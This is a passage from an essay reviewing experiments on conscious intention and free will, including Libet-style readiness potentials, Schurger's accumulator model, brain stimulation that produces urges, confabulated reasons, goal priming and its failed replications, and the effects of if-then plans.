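Libet's conclusion also assumes that the readiness potential begins when the brain starts to bring about the movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that much of it is an average of random fluctuations. Their model is a single leaky accumulator, whose activity x changes at the rate

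x′ = I − kx + noise.

Here I is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k is the leak. The person moves when x reaches a threshold. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, where the push and the leak balance. Suppose I is 0.1 per second, k is 0.5 per second and the threshold is 0.3. Then x would settle at 0.2, so the push alone never produces a movement. The person moves only when a chance fluctuation raises x to the threshold.

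These fluctuations fade gradually. With this leak, activity that is 0.1 above its usual level will on average be 0.06 above it a second later and 0.04 above it two seconds later. If we pick out every moment when activity is 0.1 above its usual level, it was also on average 0.06 above a second earlier and 0.04 above two seconds earlier. The average therefore rises towards the chosen moments, although nothing happened two seconds beforehand to start the rise. In the model, the chosen moments are only those when activity first reaches the threshold, which changes these figures but still gives a rising curve.

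Libet and colleagues considered a threshold model of this general kind in 1983, but objected that something would still have to start a consistent change when the readiness potential begins. Schurger's model requires no such trigger. The apparent start arises because researchers average only the seconds before a movement and leave out similar fluctuations that no movement followed.

Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With those settings, the model also closely reproduced the early part of the average readiness potential of 14 participants. They then interrupted people at unpredictable times with a click, the signal to press the button immediately. If activity is always drifting nearer to the threshold and away again, responses should be fastest when the click comes while activity is already near the threshold.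 The electrical signal in the half second before the click was more negative, as in a readiness potential, for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. Participants said "coincidence" if the click came just as they were about to move, and the researchers excluded those trials.

In this model, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the button press, close to when people report the urge, so Libet's long gap mostly disappears. But Schurger and colleagues say their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect random fluctuations. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, consider the evidence for the model still indirect. A rival model, in which activity climbs in a straight line at a speed that varies by chance, can also produce the readiness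 potential and the waiting times.

Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) found in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* that brain activity varied less from trial to trial as a self-initiated action approached. This is harder to explain by chance alone, and the accumulator model could reproduce it only with an added assumption. Something more regular than noise may therefore help to prepare the movement.

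If the model is right, it removes Libet's main reason for thinking that the conscious urge comes too late to matter. It doesn't show that the urge causes anything, because the model doesn't include an urge. It does include something like an intention, since the push towards moving depends on what the participant agreed to do. This push holds the goal in a very simple way, while chance determines exactly when the participant moves.

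### Choices that matter

The choice of when to flex a wrist is usually arbitrary. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences. Eighteen people saw the names of two charities and pressed a key to choose one. In some blocks of trials, their choice determined which charity might receive $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

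The participants took the consequential choices seriously. They spent about 2.3 seconds on each, compared with 1.0 second on each arbitrary choice, and 91 per cent of their consequential choices matched ratings they had given earlier. Only 52 per cent of the arbitrary choices did, about what guessing would produce. A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary key presses but not before the consequential ones. This fits Schurger's model, in which chance settles a choice only when the person has no strong reason to prefer one option.

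The strength of the evidence that the readiness potential was absent before consequential choices depends on the analysis. The first comparison was inconclusive, and Maoz and colleagues found moderate evidence of absence only after changing the period against which they measured the signal. A separate analysis of the signal's slope gave stronger support. Fourteen of the 18 people had a reliable downward slope before arbitrary choices, compared with five before consequential choices.

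The experiment is a good reason not to extend Libet's conclusion to decisions such as whom to marry or which job to take. However, it doesn't show that conscious thought made the decisions about charities, because unconscious processes could weigh two charities without producing this particular signal.

### Asking before the movement

Libet's students reported their wish after they had moved, so the movement may have affected the report. Some researchers instead interrupt people before they move. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) asked people to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Now and then a tone sounded between words, and people reported whether they had been about to type the next one. They became more likely to say yes as the estimated time of the next word approached. In the second experiment, with 28 people,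 the estimated chance of a yes reached one half about 1.3 seconds before that time. A signal resembling the readiness potential was also stronger before the tone when people said yes.

If people are aware of an intention that early, Libet's gap may arise partly because he asked people too late. But someone who has just thought of "giraffe" would probably say that she was about to type it, even if she was mainly aware of the word. The researchers also had to estimate when she would have typed, because the tone stopped her.

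Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, got a different result with a plain key press. Participants had to stop if they heard a tone and then say whether they had been preparing to move. The readiness potential appeared before tones that came too late for people to stop, but on trials where they did stop, it did not distinguish "yes" answers from "no" answers. When the researchers counted failures to stop as "yes" trials, they found a signal like the one in some earlier studies, so those studies may have picked up movements that were already under way. Typing a word involves more than pressing the space bar, so both results could be correct.

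One experiment suggests that what happens after an intention can affect when people say they had it. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a man paralysed by a spinal injury. Electrodes in his motor cortex detected his attempts to close his hand, and a computer then stimulated his forearm muscles to close it. The researchers could switch off the stimulation while leaving the intention in place. He said he had the intention only 71 milliseconds before the movement when the hand closed, but about 200 milliseconds earlier when it stayed still.

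A movement may make people remember the intention before it as later than it was. If a person's memory placed her wish 600 milliseconds before a movement, and her report was an average that gave the time of the movement twice as much weight as that memory, she would report the wish at 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet's figure could then be correct about what people report but wrong about when they first felt the wish. The evidence comes from one man, though, and his timing was generally about half a second early. The researchers also switched off the movement for whole blocks of trials, so he may have known that his hand would not close, which could have changed the intention itself.

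### Urges from an electrode

Surgeons sometimes stimulate a patient's brain to find areas they must not damage. Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, tested 299 places on the inner surfaces of the brain in 13 patients with epilepsy. At 15 of them, in four patients, a weak current produced an urge to move or a sense that a movement was about to happen. At some of these places a stronger current produced a movement, occasionally in a different limb from the one the patient had felt an urge to move.

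Electrical stimulation of the medial frontal cortex seems rarely to produce an urge without a movement. *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex* (Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2018) examined 452 stimulations in 38 patients and found only two that did.

*Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget et al., 2009) provides the best-known evidence that feeling and movement can occur without each other. It describes seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating the lower parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong wish to move a limb or to speak. With more current, they believed they had done so, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor region, further forward, made their mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved.

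These cases show that people can feel an intention without acting on it and move without feeling one, but not that an ordinary intention has no effect. An electrode in the visual cortex can make someone see a flash when there is no light, but we don't conclude that she never sees real light. Few patients took part, and *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one had a tumour near the site where stimulation produced the wish to move. *Free will debates* adds that nobody tested whether patients could tell an urge produced by an electrode from one of their own.

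Some evidence comes from brain damage rather than electrodes. According to *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder*, people with a stroke injury to the lower parietal lobe report their intention as occurring closer to the time of the movement than other people do. Their awareness of the intention seems to depend on an area that they don't need for starting a simple movement.

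### Taking credit and giving reasons

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argued in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) that people infer that they willed an action when a matching thought comes shortly before it and nothing else seems to have caused it. In their experiment, a student and the experimenters' accomplice both rested their fingers on a board attached to a computer mouse and moved a cursor among pictures of small objects. They stopped every half minute or so, and the student rated how far she had intended the stop. On some trials the accomplice had secret instructions to stop at, say, a swan, and the student heard the word "swan" through headphones.

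Students gave higher ratings when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. Wegner came to regard the experience of conscious will as an illusion. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that people can take credit for a movement somebody else made. The student had trouble telling who had stopped the cursor because the other person also had a hand on the board. Someone may mistake a stranger for a friend on a bad telephone line and still reliably recognise that friend across a table. The feeling of will may depend on an inference, as Wegner and Wheatley thought, and still usually be correct.

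Split-brain patients can be wrong about why they acted. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left from a set of pictures. The left half of his brain had not seen the snow, and he explained that the claw goes with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

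The patient gave a false reason without seeming to guess. But the speaking half of the brain had no ordinary way to learn about the snow, so we can't tell from this case how often people with intact brains do the same. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested 120 people with intact brains. Each person chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they went on to explain why they preferred a face they had rejected. Healthy people can therefore also be badly wrong when they explain their choices afterwards. But these people had all deliberately picked a face, so a person can invent a reason for a choice they really intended to make.

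### Goals that people don't know they have

John Bargh and colleagues went further, claiming in *The Automated Will* (2001) that people can pursue a goal without knowing they have it. In one experiment, students first solved a word puzzle, and some were given a version containing words such as "win" and "achieve". These students found more words in later puzzles. In another experiment, 57 per cent of those who had seen such words kept working after being told to stop, compared with 22 per cent of the others. In *The Unconscious Will* (2010), Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts proposed that a cue sets such a goal when the person associates the result with something pleasant. In one of their experiments, people squeezed a handle harder if they had been shown words about exertion, too briefly to notice, along with pleasant words.

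These experiments would be strong evidence for goal-holders that work outside awareness, but the effects have often failed to replicate. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues ran two replications of experiments from the 2001 paper and found no effect on performance. Bargh had reported in 1996 that students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated this test in 2012 with 120 people, timed them with infrared beams, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, people slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to.

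The claim that a stray word can give someone a new goal has weak support. Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined more than a hundred studies in 2016 and found an average effect of about 0.35 standard deviations, which they thought selective publication had inflated only slightly. But combining studies can't correct for researchers who tried several analyses and reported the one that showed an effect, so direct replications deserve more weight.

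The failed replications tested whether people can acquire a goal without knowing it, so they don't count against goals that someone adopted knowingly and then stopped thinking about, such as the woman's plan to buy milk.

### Plans that change behaviour

Peter Gollwitzer, a psychologist who worked with Bargh on the 2001 experiments, also collected the best evidence that stated intentions matter. He studies if-then plans, which specify when and how a person will act on a goal she already has, such as "If I reach the corner on my way home, then I will turn left to the shop." Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). People who made such plans did better than those who did not, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical planner does better than about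 74 per cent of people without a plan.

A larger analysis by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) covered 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. Effects outside the laboratory can be smaller. Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported in 2011 that 33.1 per cent of a company's employees got a flu vaccination when invited to, and that the figure was 4.2 percentage points higher among employees whose invitation prompted them to write down a date and time. Mariana Carrera and colleagues found in 2018 that planning gym visits did not make members go more often.

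In many of these studies, researchers chose at random who would make a plan, so the planning itself must have changed what people did. This is strong evidence against the idea that an intention is only a story people tell afterwards. The plan existed before the action, the person could state it, and they would have been less likely to act without it.

It is less clear that consciousness caused the behaviour. Gollwitzer thinks a plan links a situation to a response, so that the situation later triggers the response much as it would trigger a habit. The woman might turn at the corner before she remembers why. She was conscious of the plan when she made it, but the lasting change in her brain could have produced the turn on its own. Huxley could have accepted all these results and still compared her awareness of the plan to a steam whistle. The results are also compatible with passive frame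 theory, in which conscious thoughts can inform the systems that act.

Research on plans shows that the state a person is conscious of causes her action, but it leaves open whether her being conscious of that state makes a further difference. To settle that question, some people would have to form exactly the same plan as others without being conscious of it. Nobody knows how to arrange this, because people normally have to understand an instruction consciously before they can follow it.

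### Telling an intention from a report

A distributed account can explain how a system of many parts settles on an action without explaining why the person feels that she chose it. To explain that feeling, it also needs a process that registers which of the competing actions is likely to win and makes this available for speech and memory. That process need not direct the competition, but it would have to draw on several sources, such as the person's earlier plan, the current movement and what happens next. This would explain why the feeling is usually right when those sources agree, and why an accomplice's hand or a neuroscientist's electrode can make it wrong.

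An experiment could test whether someone who reports an intention is reporting one he had before he moved. Suppose the paralysed man chooses on each trial whether to open or close his hand, and the computer reads his choice from his motor cortex. On a few trials that he can't predict, it makes his hand do the opposite. The researchers then ask which movement he had intended. If his answers match the cortical reading, he is reporting a state that existed before the movement, but if they match what his hand did, he is working out his intention afterwards.

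To show that the state causes the movement and doesn't just precede it, researchers would have to change the state beforehand, without driving the muscles directly, and see whether the action changes to match. As with the goal of naming colours in the Stroop task, the change should affect whichever movement serves the intention, not always the same one.
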